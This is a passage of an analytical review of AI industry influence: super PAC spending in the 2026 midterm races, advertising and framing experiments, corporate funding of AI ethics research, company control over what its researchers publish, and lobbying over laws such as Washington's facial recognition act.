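| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary; the Guardrails Alliance later spent $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
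| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |

The New York primary attracted by far the most money. Voters who cared about AI regulation could have chosen either Bores or Lasher. Bores had co-written the state's main law on AI safety. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as Hashim and Irwin point out. Bores's defeat was therefore not clearly a victory for Leading the Future. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponent and lost.

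In Colorado and Alabama, Public First opposed one Republican and supported another, and the Democrat won both races. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and the party's good year probably explains more of these results than the AI money does. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres contributed to the Democrats' success. That is plausible, particularly in South Carolina, where the winner, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". Separating that anger from everything else that hurt Republicans would take surveys of the same voters before and after the campaign.

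Another reason elections are a poor test of opinion on AI is that a super PAC can support a candidate with advertisements about taxes or immigration, so people who vote for that candidate have not necessarily learned anything about AI. At least one advertisement did discuss AI. In Kansas, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future bought an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican senator it supported lost, but AI groups spent only $81,000 on the race, too little to test the message in a statewide contest.

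Votes on data centres are better evidence. Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Opponents have likely already organised in the places that hold such votes, so the result does not show how American towns in general would vote. But it does fit Gallup's finding, and it shows that many people felt strongly enough to vote on the matter.

The industry's spending may even have made its problem worse. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed in June that the groups' fundraising had made AI "a more visible issue for voters". People who rarely thought about AI may have started to because billionaires were paying for advertisements about it. In April, advocacy organisations had already urged a group of Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's help. By October, Altman was saying AI money in politics was clearly not working. This was one executive's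 judgement about politics in general, but he had no obvious reason to understate the industry's success.

### What experiments have found

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message in a way that polls and elections cannot, because researchers decide at random who sees it. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with about 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Some participants saw real campaign advertisements and others saw an unrelated one. On average, a political advertisement changed people's opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect was similarly small for Democrats and Republicans, for attacks and praise, and early and late in the campaign.

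Opinions about AI might be easier to change than opinions about a presidential candidate, because fewer people have made up their minds. But an advertisement may have less effect outside an experiment, where people don't have to watch it. An effect of about this size from a Build American AI advertisement would be too small to notice in a national poll.

Companies may influence opinion more by promising to behave well than by praising their products. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) tested this outside AI in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They told voters, activists and government officials about firms that had voluntarily agreed to limit environmental damage. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

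This is the best experimental support for the critics' theory about ethics principles and industry pledges. If it carries over to AI, a joint promise from all the leading developers would reduce the demand for laws more than a single company's commercials would. The people in the experiment may have had good reason to want a milder law, because a law has less left to achieve if firms cut pollution themselves. They would be mistaken if the firms broke the promise, as OpenAI apparently did with its pledge of computing power for safety research. Outsiders can often measure the pollution from a chimney, but they may have no way to check how carefully an AI company has tested a model.

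For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments, with 10,800 participants, on how people respond to news headlines that present AI as a possible catastrophe, describe its immediate harms or emphasise its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

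That result weakens one version of the theory that firms can distract the public. Some critics suspect that companies talk about human extinction to make people forget about biased software, but these participants did not forget about it. People can apparently worry more about one danger of AI without worrying less about another. It may be similarly hard to reduce worry with good news, since a person can be pleased that AI found a tumour and still object to a data centre near their home. But the participants read only a few headlines once, and a short experiment could miss an effect that builds up over years of advertisements, product launches and interviews with executives.

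## Has corporate money changed what researchers study?

Technology companies pay for much of the research on AI, including its ethics. Several studies have counted the researchers who take this money, and a few have found that researchers with industry ties favour somewhat different topics. It is less clear that the money caused the difference, because companies may fund people who were already studying topics of interest to the companies.

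### An insider's account of a university ethics fund

Rodrigo Ochigame made the best-known accusation in 2019, in the same Intercept article that described the dispute over bail software. He had spent 14 months in Joichi Ito's AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. Ito financed many projects through the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, a $27 million programme at the Media Lab and Harvard. The fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI.

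Ochigame argued that the industry promoted "ethical AI" as a lobbying effort and used universities to make it look legitimate. He thought companies could accept voluntary principles, or laws requiring technical adjustments such as tests for bias, but not laws that banned or tightly restricted a technology. Research on how to make facial recognition fairer would suit them, because they could still sell a fairer system to the police.

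Ito told Ochigame that he had informally advised Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, on which AI ethicists Schmidt's private foundation should fund. Ito once asked Ochigame whether Schmidt should support a particular professor. Ochigame also interviewed Cynthia Dwork, lead author on a 2012 paper by Microsoft scientists that arguably founded the study of fairness in algorithms. Dwork had long worried about discriminatory advertising. By her account, Microsoft managers encouraged her to work on it because the company was developing a new advertising system and wanted to offer a service "free of regulatory problems". Microsoft therefore helped start a research field for commercial reasons, but it did so by encouraging a scientist to study something she already cared about. Ochigame believes Dwork's intentions were honest.

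His larger conclusion, that the industry's effort to shape academic research was "extremely successful", is an inference. He wrote that most well-funded work on ethical AI fitted the industry's agenda, but he did not count papers or grants. The field also had other reasons to grow. In 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica reported that risk-scoring software in a Florida county wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and many computer scientists began studying the problem.

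The fund is also an imperfect example of corporate money, because it was backed by a charity, the Knight Foundation, and two technology investors, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, rather than by a company's research budget. It still had ties to the industry, since Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. Not all the research suited companies. Ochigame's own work in Ito's group led him to oppose bail software outright. The fund also helped create an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, now called FAccT, which published the Gender Shades audit of IBM's and Microsoft's products in 2018.

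Ito did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. Several readers found the article convincing. DataEthics' *Follow the Money* suggested that the headline should have said that big tech "buys" academia. Downes, who writes about online education, was sure that "a lot of that happens all the time" outside ethics too, but gave no examples. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues later reprinted the article in *Economies of Virtue*, a book of essays on AI ethics.

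### Grants, gifts and sponsorship

Companies also gave money directly. In 2019 Facebook funded the ethics centre in Munich, and Amazon began its fairness programme with the US National Science Foundation. That April the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger warned that technology firms were funding ethics research to create the illusion of action and stall regulation, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). He wanted universities to take the debate "out of the hands of the industry".

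Amazon had less control over how its money was spent than Metzinger's warning might suggest. The NSF chose the projects through its usual review, so Amazon could not reject an applicant for criticising its products. But Amazon did help choose the subject. A scientist could apply for money to make hiring software fairer, but a study of how Amazon monitored its warehouse staff would probably not have qualified. Facebook chose both the university and the subject. Neither company's funding is evidence of what the researchers concluded.

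Companies also sponsor the conferences where researchers publish and meet. Abdalla and Abdalla found that NeurIPS, the leading conference on machine learning, had at least two large technology companies among its top sponsors every year from 2015, and more than five in later years. They also found that all but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company. The exception, a workshop on AI in finance, featured the heads of AI at four big banks. Google sponsored FAccT in each of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook did so in two.

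Workshop organisers can influence a field by deciding which version of a problem people discuss. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a workshop that Google researchers ran on federated learning, which leaves users' data on their own devices. The workshop dealt more with keeping data confidential than with privacy as a human right. Engineers who build such systems would naturally want to discuss confidentiality, but it is also the part of privacy that a company can provide without collecting less information about people's behaviour.

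FAccT has published criticism of the companies that sponsor it. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) called for more open disagreement and more challenges to power.

### The "Grey Hoodie" study

The conference figures come from the "Grey Hoodie" paper, in which Abdalla and Abdalla also tried to measure how many academics take company money. They listed 267 research professors of computer science at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

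| Professors | Had taken company money | Had not | Unknown | Share of those known | Possible share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The last column gives the share if none of the unknown professors had taken company money, and if all of them had.

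Abdalla and Abdalla stress that 58% of the ethics researchers had taken corporate money, and conclude that companies can influence what they work on. But AI professors in general had taken it at the same rate. If companies had been singling out ethics researchers to win them over, the rate would probably be higher among ethics researchers. A simpler explanation is that companies fund AI researchers, some of whom also write about ethics. A computer vision specialist needed only one paper on fairness to count in both groups.

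Equal funding rates don't rule out corporate influence, because companies could still choose ethics researchers whose views suit them. A professor who advises a government on regulating Google also has a conflict of interest if Google has paid for her research, however many of her colleagues it has funded too.

The ethics group does look different on a wider measure that adds doctoral fellowships, internships, consulting and past jobs. On this measure, 32 of 33 ethics researchers (97%) had some financial link to the companies, compared with 75 of 85 AI researchers (88%). At the AI rate, 29 of the 33 would have had one, so the gap is about three people. The paper's breakdown by university also appears to be wrong, because the AI figures for Stanford and Berkeley are identical to the ethics figures, and the figures for the four universities do not add up to the total.

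All these percentages are uncertain because Abdalla and Abdalla could not find enough information on 44% of the professors. People who win awards have a good reason to list them, so professors with informative websites may be more likely than the rest to have had company money, and the percentages may overstate how common it is. They may also understate it, because Abdalla and Abdalla treated published CVs as complete, and some professors may leave grants out.

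The study also does not cover what the professors wrote. It counted money from any point in a career and for any purpose. A professor who won a Google award for work on databases in 2009 and called for a ban on facial recognition in 2019 would appear in the table as an ethics researcher with company funding. To find out whether the money influenced their work, someone would have to compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote.

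Abdalla and Abdalla did a smaller count of commentaries in *Nature* and *Science*. Of 17 academic or industry commentaries on the social impact of AI, ten (59%) had at least one author with a past or present financial link to the companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites what appears to be the same figure as a share of ethics papers in "top AI journals", which makes it sound like the result of a much larger survey.

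A financial link evidently does not silence everyone who has one. Mohamed Abdalla discloses that he was once an intern at Google, which would put him in his own study's wider category of researchers with financial links. Google has also argued that funding can bias research when that suited the company. After the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, accused it of paying academics, Google questioned the group's work because Oracle, a rival, had funded it.

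### What the tobacco and oil companies' files revealed

The name "Grey Hoodie" refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. The public knows about such schemes because lawsuits forced the companies to hand over their files in the 1990s. The tobacco industry's research council boasted that it had spent more than $130 million on independent science, leading to nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's health effects. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, refused to fund proposals that called smoking dangerous but paid for research on whether pet birds caused lung cancer. In the oil industry, Exxon's scientists had accurately forecast global warming by the late 1970s, but the company kept the forecasts to itself, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Risks of Industry Influence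 in Tech Research*.

No court has opened a comparable archive on AI companies' research grants, so outsiders can neither show nor rule out that the companies intended to steer the field. Unlike tobacco, AI also has real benefits, and a company often funds research simply because it hopes to use the results. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that people largely think technology companies have done more good than harm. They also say they chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might bias them. Provoking that reaction may have made readers think harder, but it is not evidence about AI.

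### Whose papers other researchers read

Industry has a large presence in AI research. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Almost 28% had at least one industry author, and in 2024 more than a third did.

Gnewuch and Ruas looked at funding instead of authorship, using the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded less than 1% of the papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public and charitable funders supported about five times as many papers as companies did. The true corporate share is probably higher, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge funding, and a company may contribute computing power instead of cash.

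A typical company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for a paper with public or charitable funding and 10 for a paper that acknowledged no funding. Company money may not have caused this difference, because Gnewuch and Ruas did not match papers by subject or by the authors' previous success, and companies tend to support people who are already well known. Companies also publish tools that are widely used and cited, such as Meta's PyTorch software for building AI models.

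Some of the paper's other comparisons are weaker than they sound:

- **High-impact papers:** Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, against 4% of those with other funding. They counted 570 company-funded papers with at least 570 citations each, but 893 papers with other funding that had at least 893. The papers with other funding had to clear a much higher bar.
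- **Variation explained:** They state that the type of funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. Their figure is a correlation of 0.133, which would normally account for less than 2%.
- **Insularity:** The title says that company-funded papers are more insular. They did cite one another slightly more than other papers cited them, but papers with public funding, and those with none, favoured their own kind even more.
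- **Recent work:** Company-funded papers cited newer research, but the average difference from unfunded papers was less than three months.

Companies can also influence academics who never seek their funding. Nur Ahmed, who studies industry's role in AI, told MIT Sloan that benchmarks set by companies increasingly shape the field's research agenda. A benchmark is a standard test researchers use to compare their systems. If the best-known tests reward larger models and better chatbots, a doctoral student who wants a job will probably work on those.

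### Do company researchers avoid the subject of harm?

Company papers mentioned social issues about as often as university papers in the late 2010s. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) searched 10,772 papers from three large conferences between 2015 and 2019 for words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "security". The share of papers containing such words differed by about three percentage points between company staff and academics. A word search is a crude test, however, because this one matched any word containing "transpar" and would have counted a paper on photographing transparent glass as one about social impact.

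Newer studies find that company and university researchers examine different harms. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those from six American universities, using an OpenAI model to pick out and sort the papers on safety and reliability. Going by its totals, about 15% of the companies' papers dealt with safety or reliability, against about 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends) and on testing models before release, while academics did nearly all the work on ethics and bias.

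Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) reach a harsher conclusion in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, based on more than six million articles. They find that most AI companies do little or no research on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI, and that the companies that do such research cover a narrower range of topics than universities. The two studies are compatible, because much alignment research would count as safety research in the first but not as responsible AI research in the second.

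This division of labour suits the companies, because alignment research makes their products work better, whereas a study of how chatbots affect lonely teenagers might lead to a lawsuit. The division also has a practical explanation, which is that companies have the models and computers that alignment research needs, and universities have the sociologists and lawyers.

Neither companies nor universities paid much attention to the harms that people meet in everyday use. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with what Strauss and colleagues call high-stakes areas, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Companies may have avoided these topics for fear of what they would find, but most universities had no such motive. One reason Strauss and colleagues give is that outsiders can seldom see companies' records of how people use their products. The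 companies' figure may be too low because the study left out system cards, the documents in which companies report tests of a new model.

### The best evidence on topics

The most careful study of industry ties and research topics is about social media, but three of the four companies it covers are also major AI developers. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received their funding, or collaborated with their staff recently enough that the journal's rules would call for disclosure. They checked every funding and employment link by hand.

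About 49% of the papers had such a tie, but readers could have discovered one from only 20% of all the papers. According to UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026), the journal Science described the result as nearly a third of the research having undisclosed ties. Among papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Only 21% of authors had any ties, but almost every author with six or more papers in the sample did. About a third of the editors who handled the papers also had ties.

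The researchers then sorted the papers into five topics based on their references. If ties had nothing to do with topic, about half the papers in each group should have had them. That was true of three topics, including mental health. But ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how platforms work. A study of why users pass on false headlines puts the responsibility mainly on users, while a study of how the platform spreads them might lead to demands that the company change its product.

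We would expect this pattern if companies steered research away from their own conduct. It could arise even if no researcher changed direction. Suppose ten scientists study why people share false stories and ten study how a platform's ranking spreads them. A company gives grants only to six of the scientists who study sharing. All 20 continue their work as before, but the six can now hire assistants and publish twice as much. Soon most new papers are about users. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection.

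Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether ties to companies changed scientists' priorities or companies chose scientists whose priorities they liked. They also count co-writing a paper with a company's employee as a tie, which may involve no money. The study compared different topics, not the same researchers before and after a grant.

A company could help settle the question by releasing its records of grant applications. Researchers could then compare people who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should have been similar beforehand. If the winners' later papers moved away from the company's products and the losers' did not, the money would be the likely cause. None of these studies has made that comparison.

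### Do funded studies reach kinder conclusions?

In medicine, studies funded by drug companies report larger treatment benefits, on average, than independent studies do. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue in their 2025 article that technology companies can get similarly favorable results through their choice of methods, without faking anything.

One of their examples concerns the standard of proof. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A Meta study that found benefits for well-being used a looser limit of 10%. A joint project by Meta and academics on possible harms in the 2020 US election used a stricter method, which corrects for testing many outcomes at once. In one experiment, votes for Donald Trump were 2.6% lower among people who had stopped using the platform. The probability figure was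 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the researchers did not treat the effect as significant, although it would have met the 10% limit used in the well-being study.

The correction itself was good practice, because anyone who tests dozens of outcomes will find a few apparent effects by luck. The studies also came from different teams, and critics selected the examples. A fair test would check whether, across all of Meta's published research, its researchers consistently required more proof of harms than of benefits.

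Research on AI coding tools has a similar funding problem. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid for the controlled experiments on Copilot, including the one behind Microsoft's claim of 55% faster coding. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) judges these experiments rigorous but advises readers to allow for who paid for them. METR, an independent nonprofit, ran its own randomised trial and found that experienced developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. Funding may not explain the difference, because GitHub's volunteers wrote a small web server from scratch, while METR's worked on large projects they already knew well. Tools have also improved a lot since either trial. Isolating the effect of funding would require company-funded and independent trials of the same tool on the same tasks.

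### What companies let their own researchers publish

Companies have more direct control over the scientists they employ. In December 2020 Reuters reported, from internal documents, that Google had begun to require extra review of papers on sensitive topics. Researchers had to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations teams. A manager told the researchers who wrote one paper, about software that recommends content, to "strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. Abdalla and Abdalla overstate this by presenting the phrase as an instruction to Google's scientists in general, but the review rule did apply to whole subjects.

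That same month Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the Gender Shades audit, left Google after a dispute about a paper on the dangers of large language models. Managers had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her for refusing. Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the paper ignored relevant research. The paper appeared anyway in 2021 and became one of the most widely cited criticisms of the technology. The dispute may still have discouraged colleagues who could not risk losing their jobs.

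Companies also leave some research unpublished. In 2025 four current and former Meta employees gave the US Congress documents that they said showed Meta had hidden research on risks to children using its virtual reality headsets. They alleged that Meta had deleted evidence and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that they know of no published Facebook study of a safety measure that failed, though the company must have tried some that failed.

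Company researchers sometimes publish findings that embarrass their employers. Gebru was at Microsoft when Gender Shades exposed the errors in Microsoft's own product. In 2021 Twitter's researchers reported in PNAS that the site's ranking algorithm amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries they studied. Industry-linked scientists seem to avoid this kind of research on the platforms themselves. The following year, under a new owner, Twitter dismissed nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team.

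Microsoft has continued to publish awkward results. In 2025 its researchers and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work, and found that those who trusted it more reported thinking less critically. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), five of whose nine authors were from Microsoft, reviewed how companies put their ethical commitments into practice and reported "persistent challenges" as well as progress.

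These cases show that companies don't suppress everything unflattering, but not how much they do suppress, because outsiders see only the papers that were released. An honest researcher may also learn not to propose projects that managers are likely to block, and those projects leave no documents to leak.

### Disclosure and independent money

Better disclosure would make the effects of corporate money easier to study. Hagendorff and Meding searched more than 10,000 machine-learning papers and found only three with an explicit conflict-of-interest statement, although between 15% and 20% of the purely academic papers included thanks to a company in their acknowledgements. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to disclose financial conflicts.

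Some researchers now disclose their ties to industry in more detail. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a checklist that asks about funding, free computing power, past jobs, shares and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models. It discloses that one author worked for a bank and that a Swiss public grant paid about $70 for access to the models. With answers like these, later researchers could compare independent and company-backed work without searching hundreds of CVs.

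Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and Hagendorff and Meding cite experiments in which disclosure made the problem worse. Some readers trusted an adviser more after hearing about a conflict, and some advisers felt freer to exaggerate after disclosing one. Abdalla and Abdalla want people who study the social effects of AI to take no money from the industry.

Gebru tried that approach when she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google. The institute describes itself as free from big tech's influence, and its backers include the MacArthur and Ford foundations, according to Biometric Update's *Big tech control over AI research*. Foundations also have their own preferences, and some of their money comes from technology fortunes. Omidyar helped pay for the MIT and Harvard ethics fund, and he was also funding The Intercept when it published Ochigame's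 attack on the fund.

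## Has the branding changed laws and regulation?

Lawmakers have heard a lot about the benefits of AI, and many repeat it in public, but no study has measured whether this has changed any laws. Researchers have catalogued companies' tactics, counted the sources cited in comments to US regulators, and compared what executives and senators said at hearings. The histories of individual laws are more informative because they show what companies asked for, what alternatives lawmakers had, and what the final text required.

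### Signs of capture in 100 news articles

Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of their 27 mechanisms of capture in the 100 news articles they studied. They drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection researchers had built up in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI policy from three periods that included the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In a summary on their website, they say that all 100 articles came from around these events, but according to the paper, only the Reuters reports did.

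The two samples gave very different results:

| Found in the article | Forum sample (25 articles) | Reuters sample (75 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| The argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Complaints about "red tape" | 28% | 11% |
| No capture at all | 0% | 15% |

Neither column shows how common lobbying is. The forum collection deliberately included only articles about regulation and capture, so it was bound to contain a lot about lobbying. Reuters reporters at a summit probably write more about speeches than about private meetings, so their articles would miss much of the lobbying.

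Two members of the team labelled each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44 and shared none for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and kept only the labels they could both accept. For example, one had classed a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government, but the team dropped that label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. Such discussions remove mistakes, but the early disagreement suggests that another team using the same categories would reach a different total.

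Many of the 249 instances also have little to do with making law. The second most common category, after attempts to shape public debate, was avoiding or breaking existing laws on copyright, privacy, competition and employment. For example, a company that trains a model on books without permission may owe their writers money, but this doesn't involve persuading legislators.

In 49 of the articles in their study, Birhane and colleagues found arguments that they read as attempts to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Arguments about economic competitiveness appeared in 12. The claim that humanity needs AI to flourish was among the less common. Opponents of regulation in these articles therefore talked more about the harms of regulation than the benefits of AI.

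Birhane and colleagues report that officials adopted the industry's framing in five of the articles containing the argument that regulation stifles innovation, and in eight of those about competitiveness. These numbers are small, and an official may talk about competitiveness because voters want jobs. The researchers also do not report how often ethics washing, or claims about AI's benefits, appeared alongside the argument about innovation.

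Birhane and colleagues call their work "primarily descriptive and interpretive" and say it cannot show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. The count of news articles does not establish that conclusion, though it may be right.

### What companies tell regulators in writing

US federal agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite public comments before adopting it. Some scholars fear that companies can sway this process by flooding officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, leaving out very short comments and copies from mass campaigns. They then used a language model to find the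 sources each comment cited.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of commenter except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies included more than twice as many citations as businesses, and trade associations included 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. They also point out that the companies' thin sourcing is hard to reconcile with their calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

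This finding supports only limited conclusions. It compares comments of equal length, but businesses submitted more comments than any other group. Many companies also belong to trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. A chip maker could therefore send a short letter about its own products and leave the legal argument to its association. Citations are also a poor measure of inside knowledge. A company can describe its own unpublished safety tests without citing anything, and so give the agency information that no university could.

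Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the 40 proposals had not led to regulation. Even an agency's reference to a comment would be weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, who found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often mention comments they reject to protect themselves in court.

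### What senators said at hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The technology industry supplied more witnesses than any other group. Leach identified three ideas that executives promoted and senators accepted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

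Leach argues that senators often left out the qualifications attached to claims about AI. Her best example concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat. Another of her examples fits less well, because Senator Dick Durbin did qualify his remarks, speaking of AI's "potential" and of what drug companies "could" do with it.

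The senators did not necessarily get these ideas from the witnesses. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive, William Dally, saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing, four months before Dally spoke at the third. Some of the boldest claims about AI's benefits also came from outside the industry. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist well known for warning about AI, estimated the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

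Belief in AI's benefits also did not stop senators from wanting strict rules. Leach criticises Blumenthal for thinking that AI development would not be paused. Yet in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed that developers of advanced models should need a licence. IBM had argued at the first hearing for its much lighter "precision regulation". Congress did not adopt the senators' plan, but it passed unusually few laws of any kind in those two years. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a list of more than 150 federal bills on AI from that Congress, so lawmakers were at least willing to propose rules.

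### What policy experts thought

Wei and colleagues asked experts in early 2024 how AI companies influence American policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other method, followed by direct advocacy in 13. Companies set the agenda partly by warning that regulation would let China win an "arms race" and by steering discussion towards some harms and away from others. An AI ethics researcher complained that military and police uses were being ignored because attention was on generated text and images.

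A few of the methods the experts described are forms of beneficial-AI branding. A think tank leader said that companies were "selectively sharing examples" of responsible use to suggest less need for regulation. Another mentioned a $25 million campaign by TechNet, a trade association, to advertise good uses of AI. Some thought that politicians liked to be seen with "the cool tech CEO", which would make a company's glamour useful even if nobody believed its advertisements. But none of the interviewees could say how well the public relations campaigns worked.

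Most of the experts interviewed did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy. Their opinions are informed, but they did not measure the industry's influence, and they spoke before several of the main state laws existed. They also described companies using far more direct methods than branding. Industry employed 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington, D.C., in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite.

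### Facial recognition in Washington State

Microsoft's campaign for rules on facial recognition is one of the clearest cases of a company's public message becoming law. As Microsoft recalled in *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, it urged the technology industry in 2018 to avoid a commercial race to the bottom. Many campaigners wanted governments to stop using the technology rather than regulate it, and in May 2019 San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using it.

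Washington, Microsoft's home state, chose to regulate facial recognition. The legislature passed Senate Bill 6280 on 12 March 2020, and Governor Jay Inslee signed it on 31 March. *Microsoft praises facial recognition regulation progress* reports a vote of 27 to 21. The law requires public agencies to report on their use of facial recognition, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft president calls Washington state’s new facial recognition law ‘significant breakthrough’*. Police generally need a warrant or court order for continuing surveillance or real-time identification, except in emergencies. A person must review important decisions, and suppliers must allow independent tests for accuracy and bias, according to ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*.

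The legislature had a stricter alternative in two bills, supported by the ACLU of Washington, that would have halted the government's use of facial recognition while affected communities decided "if, and not just how" anyone should use it. The ACLU opposed SB 6280 and warned that weak safeguards would make the spread of surveillance look legitimate. Inslee signed the bill but vetoed a section creating a working group with seats for those communities. The ACLU said it was "extremely disappointed" in its *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law*.

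Microsoft's direct access to the legislature explains the bill's contents better than the company's public statements do. The bill's main sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft as a programme manager. This was not necessarily improper, because Washington's legislature is part-time and many members have other jobs, but it gave the company a connection that most campaigners lacked. The ACLU also says that Microsoft strongly supported the first version of the bill, which the group thought undermined existing protections in the state constitution.

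Microsoft also had a commercial interest. Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law* quotes the company's president, Brad Smith, as writing that the law would "accelerate market forces to address the risk of bias". Compulsory testing would favour whichever supplier did best in the tests. In the 2019 follow-up to the Gender Shades audit, Microsoft's product misclassified about 1.5% of darker-skinned women, and Amazon's about 31%. This commercial interest does not make the requirement a bad one, because independent testing also benefits the public.

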